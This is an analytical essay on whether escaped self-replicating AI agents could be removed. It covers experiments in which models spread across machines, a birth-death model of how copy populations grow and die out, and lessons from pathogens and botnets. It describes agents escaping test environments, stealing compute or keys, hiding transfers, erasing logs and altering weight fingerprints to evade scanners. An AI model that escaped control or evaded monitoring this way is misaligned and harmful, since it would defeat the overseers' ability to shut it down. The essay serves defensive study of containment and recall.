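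*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a test in which researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 each. No single box could hold Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so the researchers gave each box a few of its layers. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed it needs about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, and an agent may have to write many thousands to install a model on an unfamiliar machine. People had set up the boxes, so the test examined only whether the hardware could run the model.

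A model small enough for one such device is much faster but less dependable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes putting a model with 1 billion parameters on a home controller that also had 4 gigabytes of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, over thirty times the speed of the TV boxes. But it passed only six of eight simple checks, and when asked about a garage light missing from its device list, it produced a command to switch the light on. The version with 4 billion parameters needed more memory than the controller had to spare.

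In another test, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware it had not seen before. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, the types included a Mac, a gaming GPU and a small Nvidia board, and the model it installed was Llama 3.1-8B. When the researchers let agents leave notes for their successors, the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, with no change to the weights. Letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, apparently because it could not produce useful questions.

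The test that drew the most attention used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, all imitating Android devices. An agent on one machine had to find the others, copy files to them, run a model on each and start the next generation. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from Z.AI, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the fifth.

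The machines required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. GLM-5.2 was too big for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. The model it installed was again Llama 3.1-8B. Switching off that server would have ended the spread, so the experiment did not test the premise that copies have no common off switch.

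Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, criticized the study the next day. Nolan quotes him as saying it "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the machines had no login. According to the Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar criticisms, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

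The instructions matter only to someone worried about an AI that escapes unprompted, since a criminal would give the same ones. The missing login is a more serious weakness, because most attempts on a well-maintained device would presumably fail at that step. Kurtzer is also right that the eight-machine test did not show self-replication in the strict sense, since GLM-5.2 never copied itself. But five months earlier, Palisade had already shown a model breaking into machines and installing its own weights. Kurtzer's criticism therefore weakens the claim about cheap devices much more than the general claim that models can copy themselves.

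Zhou and Freeman write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", because the model that could spread was too large to run on the devices and the smaller one they ran there had not spread. They roughly estimate that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 on the copying test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Even then, a small model would have to get into devices that do require a login and do all its planning at the speed of a TV box.

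Even a very large population of this kind would have modest computing power. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes, and the researchers estimate that their combined computing power would equal about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). At the prices Air and colleagues quote, anyone could rent that many chips for $100–160 an hour.

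### Copies that nobody tried to remove

The most important premise, that removing the copies would be slower than their spread or require sacrifices people would not accept, has the least evidence. The Palisade chain ran for under three hours and the Toronto worm for a week at a time, and the researchers chose when to stop both. The researchers also supplied all the hosts, so no agent had to pay for its GPU and no owner investigated a slow machine or an odd bill.

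The claim that no single switch could shut down every copy is an inference from how the copies work. *Compositional Threat Analysis* argues that a widely spread worm could survive the loss of its original server. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

There are arguments both for and against self-copying being easy to detect, but no measurements. Air and colleagues note that their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, which would make it harder to write one rule that catches them all. Stanciuc reports that Zhou and Freeman expect each copy between household devices to take a day or more, and expect the large transfers to be visible to internet providers because TV boxes do not normally send one another big files.

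It is unclear whether the existing results overstate or understate how well AI agents can copy themselves. The targets were weaker than most real machines, which made the agents look more capable. But Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help their worm hide, and Air and colleagues did not train their models for the task, so a determined criminal could build something more capable than either team did.

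An experiment on removal would need a second team to try to clear the network while the agents spread, using the tools and authority that real defenders have. Researchers would count the running copies over time and record how much labour the clean-up took and how much service was lost. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network publicly and are arranging for vetted researchers to request access to the worm, so other groups may soon be able to run such an experiment.

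## When a population of copies survives and when it dies out

Nobody has yet tried to remove AI copies while they spread, but a short calculation shows what the outcome would depend on. The second premise of the irreversibility argument is that copies can keep themselves running and multiply without help. The fourth is that removing them is either slower than their spread or too costly. Apart from cost, both premises depend on how fast a copy makes new copies and how long it lasts.

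### Growth, loss and luck

Suppose that each running copy makes an average of b new working copies a day while free hosts are plentiful, and that copies disappear at a rate of d per copy per day, because an owner wipes a machine, a bill goes unpaid or an account closes. An average copy then lasts 1/d days and makes b/d new ones in that time, so b/d is the reproduction number. The population grows if b is larger than d and dies out if b is smaller.

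Growth slows as the hosts fill up. If copies occupy N of the K usable hosts, a fraction 1 − N/K of the hosts a copy finds will be free. The population then gains bN(1 − N/K) copies a day and loses dN. It settles where gains and losses balance, at N = K(1 − d/b).

The second premise means that b exceeds d when nobody is hunting the copies. The fourth means that b still exceeds d after defenders have raised d as far as they can or will. The second could easily be true of a system for which the fourth is false.

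A small population can die out by luck even if b exceeds d. Let q be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The copy either disappears before it reproduces, with probability d/(b + d), or first makes a second copy, with probability b/(b + d). Both lines then have to die out, which has probability q². So q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d). The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the extinction probability is the smaller of the two. For n copies whose fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is (d/b)ⁿ if b exceeds d, and 1 otherwise.

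Real copies would not be fully independent, because they share software. One discovery might let a defender remove many at once, so the formula probably understates the chance of extinction.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured b or d for escaped copies, so the values here are assumed. Suppose the population doubles every 3 days when nobody interferes, consistent with the "days" that Zhou and Freeman expected for household devices. Suppose also that d, the rate at which copies disappear from ordinary causes, is 0.05 a day, so that an average copy lasts 20 days. Doubling in 3 days means growing by 0.231 a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3), so b is 0.231 + 0.05, or about 0.281. On average, each copy makes 5.6 others before it disappears.

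To recall the copies, defenders have to push d above 0.281, which means cutting a copy's average lifetime to less than about 3.6 days.

| Loss rate per day | Average lifetime of a copy | Growth while hosts are plentiful | Chance that 10 copies die out | Copies that a million usable hosts end up holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no takedowns) | 20 days | Doubles every 3 days | 3 in 100 million | 822,000 |
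| 0.15 | 6.7 days | Doubles every 5 days | 0.2% | 466,000 |
| 0.25 | 4 days | Doubles every 22 days | 31% | 110,000 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 days | Halves every 37 days | Certain | None |

Takedowns that cut the average lifetime from 20 days to 4 would eliminate 87 per cent of the copies on a million hosts but would not achieve recall. Cutting the lifetime by another 16 hours would achieve recall, but clearing such a large population would take more than a year. With an average lifetime of 2 days, clearing it would take about two months. Defenders would also have to continue until no copies were left. If they relaxed with 1,000 copies left, the population would return to half its original size in about a month.

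Acting early makes the copies more likely to die out by luck and, more importantly, makes removing them less work. With d at 0.25, ten copies have a 31 per cent chance of dying out by luck, but a hundred copies have a chance of only about 8 in a million, and at the undisturbed rate ten copies become a hundred in ten days. Holding d at 0.25 requires 20 takedowns a day when there are 100 copies, and about 22,000 a day when there are 110,000.

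According to Air and colleagues, the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. If detection removes copies after 10 days on average, on top of the ordinary losses, the model's loss rate is the 0.15 shown in the table, and the population keeps growing. This result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If copies doubled every day, recall would require an average lifetime below 1.3 days, while an average of two weeks would be short enough if they took 30 days to double.

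The average loss rate can mislead when hosts differ. Suppose 80 per cent of new copies land on well-run machines, where they last a day, and 20 per cent land on neglected ones, where they last 20 days. The average loss rate for a new copy is 0.81 a day, almost three times b, but the average lifetime is 4.8 days, which is above the limit of 3.6, so the population grows. The copies on neglected machines sustain this growth, so recall depends much more on the least-watched hosts than on the big cloud companies that are easiest to contact.

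In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie says that the agent needs to persist in only one place to spread again. That is a fair description of a world without defences, where a lone survivor in the example has an 82 per cent chance of starting a lasting population. The chance falls to 11 per cent with d at 0.25, and to zero if defenders hold d above b. A hidden survivor is therefore a reason to keep defences in place, but it doesn't make recall impossible.

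### When agents help one another

The simple model assumes that each copy works alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens if agents work together to break into new machines. They count an agent as a member of the population only if it can help add more members, so a machine that only stores the weights does not count. New members need not be copies, since agents might recruit AI systems that are already running.

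For agents working alone, the result matches the simple model. The population grows only if each agent's attempts to add others succeed often enough to make up for losses, and population size makes no difference. When agents collaborate, a larger group is more likely to succeed, so there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

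In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a joint attempt by 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and the population needs 20 per cent to break even. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent, so the group breaks even at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see the population decline and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any scale. OpenAI's published testing has such a gap, because its results for groups of agents on security tasks stop at 16, although it has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem.

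The critical size of 463 is only an illustration, and it would fall to about 86 if the benefit of collaboration were twice as strong. Crawley and Tanaka also make two assumptions that favour the agents: hosts never become scarce, and a large group loses the same fraction of its members as a small one. They note, however, that larger populations may be easier to detect.

They treat the critical size mainly as a danger, but it would also help with recall. If agents needed to collaborate to spread, defenders could push the population below the critical size, and it would then shrink on its own without their having to find the last copy. This would not work if each copy could sustain itself alone.

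### Rent and income

A copy that rents its host has to pay for it, and at $1 an hour, one accelerator costs $8,760 a year. More powerful chips cost more. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives a price of $100–200 for two days on an Nvidia H200, or roughly $18,000–37,000 a year.

Segerie sets the threshold at $1 an hour, and says that an agent that can earn this continuously sets off "something like an exponential process". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) has a similar idea called "yield", the number of new AI instances that one instance's resources can finance in a normal cycle. It defines an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. In a population that funds itself, yield largely determines b.

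A small difference in earnings can determine whether a population of copies grows or dies out. If a new copy needs a day's rent, $24, in advance, an existing copy needs a surplus of $6.74 a day to make 0.281 new copies a day. Including its own rent, it has to earn about $1.28 an hour, and a population whose members earn that much can double every 3 days. If they earn only 95 cents an hour, they can't cover their rent of $1 an hour, and the population runs out of money.

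A population of copies could not keep growing for long, because a large one would need a great deal of income. The 110,000 copies in the worked example would owe about $960 million a year in rent. If they all sold similar freelance work or ran similar frauds, they would compete with one another and each earn less. Segerie expects the number of copies to level off for a reason like this, and argues that the remaining population would still be hard to shut down. A population at a plateau does survive, but it is fragile if it stopped growing because its members barely cover their rent. In the model, b has then fallen to equal d, so anything that raises costs or shortens lifetimes will shrink the population.

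### Amodei's botnet warning and the leash

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. The best-known recent warning about a lasting population of AI agents came that September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei (2026) worried that within 6–12 months (March to September 2027) a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm might seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

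*The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026) collects conflicting views from security specialists on this threat. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between concept and reality. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers.

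Whether the botnet could be recalled depends on the word "persistent", but most of these replies are about the word "entire". The 110,000 copies in the worked example would occupy a tiny part of the internet and would still be there years later. Even if Dhamani is right about a takeover, recall would be no easier. But Notch's complaint is fair, because Amodei does not explain where the swarm would run or how long each agent would last.

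Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, raised an objection that does concern persistence. He told Sabin that an AI swarm has "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" because it needs models and computing power, while traditional botnets hijack devices at little ongoing cost. The provider of a commercial model can watch the swarm's activity and cut it off, and if the swarm uses an open-weight model, someone has to pay for the computing.

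Agents could steal what they need. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technologies, says an escaped system could hack more hardware or find ways to get money. He says nobody could turn it off, because either it would be paying for its service or the people paying would not know it was there. Criminals already do something similar in cryptojacking, when they break into other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. Agents could also steal the keys that customers use to access commercial models and charge their usage to those customers, though the provider could cancel the keys.

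Stealing computing power loosens Lee's leash but doesn't remove it. An agent on a stolen GPU doesn't need an income, so the price of computing no longer limits b. But d is likely to be higher than on an honestly rented machine, because the GPU's owner wants to use it, pays for its electricity, and may investigate if it is busy at the wrong times. Ordinary botnets avoid this problem by running on devices that people forget about. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department announced action against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. These devices can flood a website with traffic, but they are far too weak to run a capable model on their own. If useful models could run on them, the leash would become much looser, which is why Anthropic's device tests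 matter even though no model has yet spread that way unaided.

### Small copies on many hosts, able copies on few

An agent's ability mostly affects b and d, while the size of its model mostly affects K. The most able models need the most memory, so gains in ability tend to come with a lower K. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that fears of an AI spreading across the internet were unrealistic for now, because the smartest models need massive data centres and very little infrastructure in the world can host them. He added that the fears would feel more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could copy itself onto other systems. The Palisade experiments had provided that evidence for small models four months earlier, but his point about the largest ones still holds.

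In the model, a shortage of hosts can make a population of copies die out quickly. If b stays at 0.281 and d at 0.25, but only 100 hosts in the world can run the AI and are open to it, the population would settle at about 11 copies and die out by chance after about three months on average. With a million hosts and the same rates, the average time to extinction would be longer than the age of the universe. So a capable AI that few hosts can run could die out under takedowns that a mediocre one with many hosts would survive indefinitely, unless its ability also gave it a much higher b or a much lower d. It might, since a more capable AI could get into better-defended machines and hide there for longer.

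There may be millions of machines with enough memory for a small model, but most are useless to an agent that cannot get into them. Hintze found that some relevant skills appear only above a certain model size. He asked a range of models to write a program that trains a tiny language model, which then has to reproduce the program. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that he ran locally succeeded. Writing such a program is harder than copying a file, so the results are only a rough guide to what a small copy could do on an unfamiliar machine.

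The number of hosts can also affect b directly. If an agent searches for hosts more or less at random, it finds them half as often when there are half as many, so securing machines slows the spread as well as lowering the ceiling. In the worked example, defenders who relied on this alone would have to secure about 82 per cent of the usable hosts to stop the growth. If takedowns had already raised d to 0.25, they would need to secure only a little over 11 per cent. These figures don't measure how hard the machines would be to secure, and Ortutay notes that for small companies, schools and hospitals, patching software and building defences can take years.

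### Do unmaintained copies decay?

So far we have treated b and d as constant, but in practice they would change over time. Some people expect escaped copies to fall behind because vendors patch the flaws that the copies exploit, accounts lapse, owners replace their devices, and defenders get newer models while the copies keep the old one. Segerie and others instead expect copies to repair and improve themselves faster than defenders can respond.

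The sources of decay differ greatly in strength. If owners replace a device every three years, this adds about 0.001 a day to the loss rate, which makes almost no difference to a population that doubles in days. If stolen logins and hosting accounts last a month on average, they add about 0.03 a day, which is more than half of the ordinary losses in the example. Patching could matter most. If patches and better defences halve b every six months and the agent finds nothing new to exploit, b in the worked example would fall below d after about 15 months, and the population would then shrink by itself. If takedowns had already raised d to 0.25, this would take about one month, so even slow decay can finish a recall that takedowns have almost achieved.

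The assumption that the agent finds nothing new is doubtful. The Toronto worm used flaws newer than its model by reading published warnings, so a frozen model can gain new knowledge if it can look things up. Its reasoning ability stays fixed, however, and defenders with better models can read the same warnings and patch first. Defenders probably have the advantage on machines that someone maintains, but old flaws keep working on machines that nobody patches, so a copy there has little need to adapt.

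Accumulated copying errors are less of a threat to AI copies than to living things, because a computer can copy a weights file exactly and check the result. Hintze points out that exact copies do not evolve, because natural selection needs inherited variation. Segerie forecasts that selection would favour the copies best at hiding and surviving, but that would require some other source of variation.

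Hintze tested several, using very small models. In one set of experiments, each model changed some of its own weights at random before passing them on. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful changes piled up faster than selection could remove them. Twelve others at that rate survived by disabling the line of code that made the random changes, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Across all four rates, the surviving models improved only from 50 per cent correct to between 57 and 60 per cent at the task he was selecting for.

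He also trained a new model on the output of a real one with 0.6 billion parameters. After about two days of training on an H200 GPU, the new model had only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on standard tests. A lineage that reproduced this way would get worse with each generation, and each generation would take a lot of computation.

These results make blind evolution of the weights look like a poor way for copies to adapt. An agent could do better by copying its weights exactly and then fine-tuning them, meaning training them a little further on new examples, which Hintze considers possible but did not test. Segerie suggests that an agent could alter itself slightly in this way so that its file no longer matched the digital fingerprint scanners were looking for. That would be easy, since changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, but it would defeat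 only the crudest searches.

An agent can also improve the text it passes on without changing its weights. In Anthropic's tests, notes from earlier agents made later generations more successful at installing a model. In Palisade's container tests, the largest Qwen did worse from one round to the next, but each round had a different target, so inheritance may not have been the cause. Neither experiment ran long enough, or against enough opposition, to show whether a real population would improve or decline.

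The most effective upgrade would probably be to download a newer open-weight model and run that instead. An agent that did this would fall behind only as far as the public models did. But the newer model might need more memory than the old hosts have, and its training might make it refuse to copy itself. The largest Qwen often refused when Palisade instructed it to do so, so many new members of a population that upgraded this way could refuse too.

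## The comparison with escaped pathogens

The reproduction number comes from the study of epidemics. Unlike the AI experiments, epidemics also provide a record of attempts to remove something that was already spreading. Some of these attempts failed almost immediately. Others succeeded, taking months against SARS and 50 years against the cattle disease rinderpest.

### Releases that nobody could reverse

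In June 1952 the owner of an estate at Maillebois, in north-western France, injected two wild rabbits with myxoma virus to reduce the number of rabbits on his land. The virus gives European rabbits swollen heads and skin tumours, and usually kills them. It spread through western Europe, Ireland and Britain despite strenuous efforts to stop it (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015, *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*). Wild rabbit numbers fell by 90 to 95 per cent in France and by 99 per cent in the United Kingdom.

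The people fighting myxomatosis had some advantages. Sick rabbits were easy to recognise, and a related virus served as a vaccine, which people in France gave to farmed and wild rabbits. But fleas and mosquitoes carried the disease among wild rabbits that nobody could round up, and some people wanted it to spread and deliberately introduced it into Britain in 1953. The virus is still endemic in many European countries, according to *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha-MYXV in European Brown Hares*, and in 2018 a strain that infects hares appeared in Spain.

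In 1995 Australian researchers were testing rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, another virus that kills rabbits, in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, 4 km off the coast of South Australia. On 23 September it began to spread between the pens. Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, date its arrival on the mainland to about 1 October, but nobody found an infected carcass there until 12 October. By that day or the next, the virus may have reached two places more than 300 km away, probably on flies.

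Officials had prepared a plan, Operation Garter, for such an escape, but it failed, as Effler (2015) notes in a review of Brian Cooke's book *Australia's War against Rabbits*. Rabbit numbers fell by 60 per cent nationwide, and in 1996 Australia began using the virus on purpose. After an illegal release in New Zealand in 1997, farmers reportedly put infected rabbits through blenders and spread the mixture on carrot bait.

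The H1N1 influenza that returned in 1977 probably came from a frozen sample. H1N1 viruses had stopped circulating among people in 1957, but in May 1977 one appeared in three places in China and then spread worldwide. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, report that one of its surface proteins differed from that of strains from about 1950 in only four of 566 amino acids. The protein would have changed far more if the virus had been passing from person to person in the intervening years. They consider a vaccine trial that went wrong the likeliest source, while Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, attribute it to an accidental release during laboratory work. The strain was mild and mainly affected people aged 26 or younger, who had no immunity to it. It kept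 circulating until a new pandemic strain displaced it in 2009.

### Recalls that worked

Doctors first recognised SARS, a severe lung infection, in February 2003. It infected 8,098 people in nearly 30 countries and killed 774, according to *Clinical and epidemiological predictors of transmission in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*. Health services contained it that year without a vaccine, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts.

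Isolating patients can stop an outbreak by itself only if the average patient infects fewer than one other person before symptoms show. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) express this as a limit: the share of transmission that happens before or without symptoms must be less than one divided by the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. For SARS in Hong Kong that number was 2 to 4, so the limit was between 25 and 50 per cent. The actual share was under 11 per cent, because patients become most infectious several days after they fall ill. For pandemic influenza, Fraser and colleagues estimated a share of 30 to 50 per cent, so isolation alone fails once the reproduction number passes about 2 or 3.

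In 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus escaped six times from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, and health services contained it every time. Dhawan and colleagues describe the worst case, in which a student in Beijing infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined at least 747 people. But SARS also has an animal reservoir, so the virus remained in animals after health services had eliminated it in people.

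A leak of foot-and-mouth virus in 2007 is perhaps the closest parallel to an outbreak of self-copying AI, because every host had an owner, as computers do. The virus escaped through a damaged waste pipe at Pirbright, in southern England, and infected cattle nearby. Dhawan and colleagues give it a reproduction number of about 15, compared with about 4 for a 2001 epidemic that cost Britain $16 billion. Yet the 2007 virus reached only eight premises and cost about £200 million. The outbreak stayed small partly because farmers have to report the disease and officials could order a cull, which killed 1,578 animals. Livestock were also sparse in the area. But officials declared the outbreak over and lifted restrictions too early, and the virus re-emerged in September.

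Smallpox and rinderpest are the only diseases that people have eradicated. *Challenges to global measles eradication* dates the first international resolution against smallpox to 1959 and the last natural case to 1977. The official declaration followed in 1980. According to *Use of 'eradication' in HIV cure-related research*, the campaign had strong political will and a vaccine that protected people for life, while smallpox had no animal hosts and its symptoms were hard to miss.

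Rinderpest took longer to eradicate. Fifteen African countries began a joint campaign in 1961, and success took 50 years, according to *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants*. The last confirmed outbreak was in 2001, and the disease was declared eradicated in 2011. Yearly vaccination of whole national herds had failed in Ethiopia, Uganda and Sudan. *A Novel Integrated and Labile eHealth System for Monitoring Dog Rabies Vaccination Campaigns* recounts that vaccinators succeeded there within a few years once they concentrated on the communities that had the disease.

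The last few cases of a disease can be the most expensive to eliminate. By 2013, the campaign against polio had cut cases by more than 99 per cent, at a cost of over $9 billion, but three countries still had the disease (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013, *Towards the endgame and beyond*). The original target date for eradication was 2000.

### Six conditions for recall

Klepac and colleagues also review campaigns that failed. Taken with the escapes, they suggest six conditions that make a spreading thing recallable.

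| Condition | Where it helped | Where its absence hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers are noticeable before they pass much on | SARS, smallpox | Polio, which paralyses only one in 200 people infected |
| No reserve lies out of reach | Smallpox | Yellow fever, which survives in monkeys; the 1977 influenza |
| Defenders can get to the hosts | Foot-and-mouth disease in 2007 | Myxoma virus in wild rabbits |
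| Hosts can gain lasting protection | Smallpox, rinderpest | Malaria, which became resistant to drugs while mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides |
| Spread is slow enough to trace | SARS | Rabbit haemorrhagic disease in 1995 |
| People keep working to the end, and few help it spread | Rinderpest | Yaws, where treatment stopped too early; rabbit haemorrhagic disease in New Zealand |

Recall doesn't require all six. Isolation stopped SARS without a vaccine. But having some of them isn't always enough, since myxomatosis spread through Europe's rabbits despite a vaccine and obvious symptoms.

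### AI copies under the same conditions

The limit that Fraser and colleagues derived applies directly to AI. In the worked example with a three-day doubling time, an average copy makes 5.6 others before it disappears. Even if defenders removed each copy the moment it became noticeable, they would succeed only if less than 18 per cent of the copying (one divided by 5.6) happened before that moment. An agent that carries its own weights is easiest to notice while it spreads, because it has to transfer large files. In this it resembles a SARS patient, but a SARS patient goes to hospital, whereas the owner of an infected TV box may notice nothing for years. A criminal could also tell an agent to hide its copying by sending files slowly and erasing the logs, or the agent might do so unprompted. Nobody has measured how much copying an agent could do before defenders noticed.

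Hidden stocks are a strong reason to doubt that AI copies can be recalled. A public model is stored in an unknown number of files, and the 1977 influenza shows that virus from one freezer can start spreading again 20 years after it stopped. Rinderpest is a closer parallel. In 2011, when it was declared eradicated, 44 laboratories in 35 countries still kept material containing the virus. Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022) found in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* that by 2021 only 14 institutes in 12 countries still held such material, but several directors did not know exactly what was in their stocks. Some laboratories sequenced the genomes of their samples for public databases before destroying them, and *Protection of Cattle against Rinderpest* warns that someone could rebuild the virus from published sequences.

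Rinderpest, too, survives partly as a file that nobody can delete. It still counts as eradicated because no animal has it, and institutes keep vaccine in case that changes. A recall of AI copies could succeed in the same sense if no copy were running and defenders stayed ready for a restart. Their job would be harder because the agencies know which institutes hold rinderpest, while nobody has a list of everyone who keeps a popular model.

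AI copies are easier to remove than pathogens, mainly because they run on machines that their owners can switch off, or wipe and restore from a backup. This is much easier than killing a herd or confining a patient. Most hosts, like farm cattle and unlike wild rabbits, have an owner looking after them. The exceptions are neglected devices, whose owners may not think of them as computers.

On the other hand, a computer doesn't recover by itself. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease kills a susceptible rabbit within 24 to 60 hours, and a person with SARS recovers or dies, so an outbreak ends soon after the virus stops finding new hosts, which quarantine can achieve. A copy on a quarantined machine keeps running until something stops it. If all 822,000 copies in the undisturbed population of the worked example stopped reproducing, ordinary losses would take about nine months to remove them. Defenders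 therefore have to clean hosts as well as block the spread. New hosts also keep arriving, since manufacturers sell new devices with new flaws every year, much as the rabbit disease returns when breeding produces young rabbits that can catch it.

Patching is the nearest equivalent to vaccination. To stop a disease by vaccination alone, the immune share of the population must exceed 1 − 1/R, where R is the reproduction number. Fraser and colleagues give an R of 4 to 10 for smallpox, so the threshold is 75 to 90 per cent, similar to the 82 per cent of hosts that defenders would have to secure in the AI example. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, without the physical delivery that vaccines need. But the smallpox vaccine gave lifelong protection, whereas a patch fixes one vulnerability and an agent may find another. A stolen password works even on a fully patched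 machine, and patching does not remove a copy that is already inside.

Distance slows a pathogen and limits the area defenders must search. In 2007 English officials monitored a 10 km zone for foot-and-mouth disease, and at first overlooked a link to a farm outside it. The internet has no such zones, although barriers between networks partly serve the same purpose. The Palisade chain spanned three continents in under three hours. A network that its owners have cleaned can also be reinfected from outside. At Turretfield, a research site near Adelaide, Schwensow and colleagues found that the rabbit virus behind one year's outbreak seldom closely resembled the previous year's. The virus apparently died out there and came back from elsewhere, so clearing that one population would have achieved little.

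Variation could help either side. A form of the rabbit virus that partly overcomes existing immunity appeared in France in 2010. *Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia* (Hall, Mahar and colleagues, 2015) reports its discovery in an Australian rabbit five years later. Exact copies of an agent share its weaknesses, and defenders can study a public model on their own machines. But an agent can adapt on purpose by looking up new software flaws, as the Toronto worm did, while a virus changes by chance and most of the changes are useless to it. An agent might therefore respond to defenders' measures within hours, where a virus would need months or years.

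People could also defeat a recall by helping copies survive. Landowners and farmers spread the rabbit viruses because they wanted fewer rabbits, and criminals might restart AI copies to make money from them. Few people had a similar reason to keep smallpox going. Governments supported the rinderpest campaign for decades because the disease ruined farmers, but they might not sustain a campaign against AI copies that did little visible harm.

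### Permanence and early action

The biological record supports the claim that an escape can be permanent, but it also shows that not every escape is. It doesn't give a probability. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of the seven they examine closely, only the 1977 influenza spread worldwide, but they chose those seven because other researchers had studied them well, and leaks that die out may never be recorded. Myxoma virus failed to establish itself in earlier trials in Europe and Australia. It seemed to have failed again in Australia in 1950, until it reappeared in December and spread across much of the south-east.

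Early action matters because the available control methods change as an outbreak grows. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, explain that isolation and contact tracing can contain an outbreak while cases are few, but may become infeasible once there are more cases than tracers can handle. Measures that apply to everyone, such as limits on gatherings, depend less on the number of cases but place a much greater burden on society. The AI equivalent would be a shift from cleaning individual hosts to cutting off whole networks. An escape could therefore become irreversible in practice once there are more copies than clean-up teams can handle, long before removing them becomes technically impossible.

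Even when something cannot be recalled, people can still try to control it. Thompson and colleagues point out that "under control" can mean local elimination, a reproduction number below one, or merely a manageable number of severe cases. European rabbit breeders have settled for the last of these and vaccinate their animals against a virus that nobody expects to remove.

Nobody knows how much time defenders would have after an AI escape. In the Wardang Island escape, the chance to recall the virus may have been lost within three weeks, and for 11 days of that time it was on the mainland undetected. Operation Garter was ready, but officials could not use it until they found the outbreak.

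## What computer worms and botnets show about removal

Self-spreading malware is a closer precedent for escaped AI than any disease, because it runs on the same machines AI copies would use. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and a botnet is a network of compromised devices running someone else's software. Police and technology companies have often stopped worms and botnets from doing harm, sometimes within hours, but they have rarely removed every copy.

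Eradication means reducing the number of infected machines to zero and keeping it there, and recall means the same for AI copies. Suppression means keeping the number, or the damage, low enough to tolerate. A campaign can succeed at suppression and fail badly at eradication, as the one against the Conficker worm did.

### Conficker

Researchers detected the Conficker worm in November 2008. It got into Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Later versions also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords.

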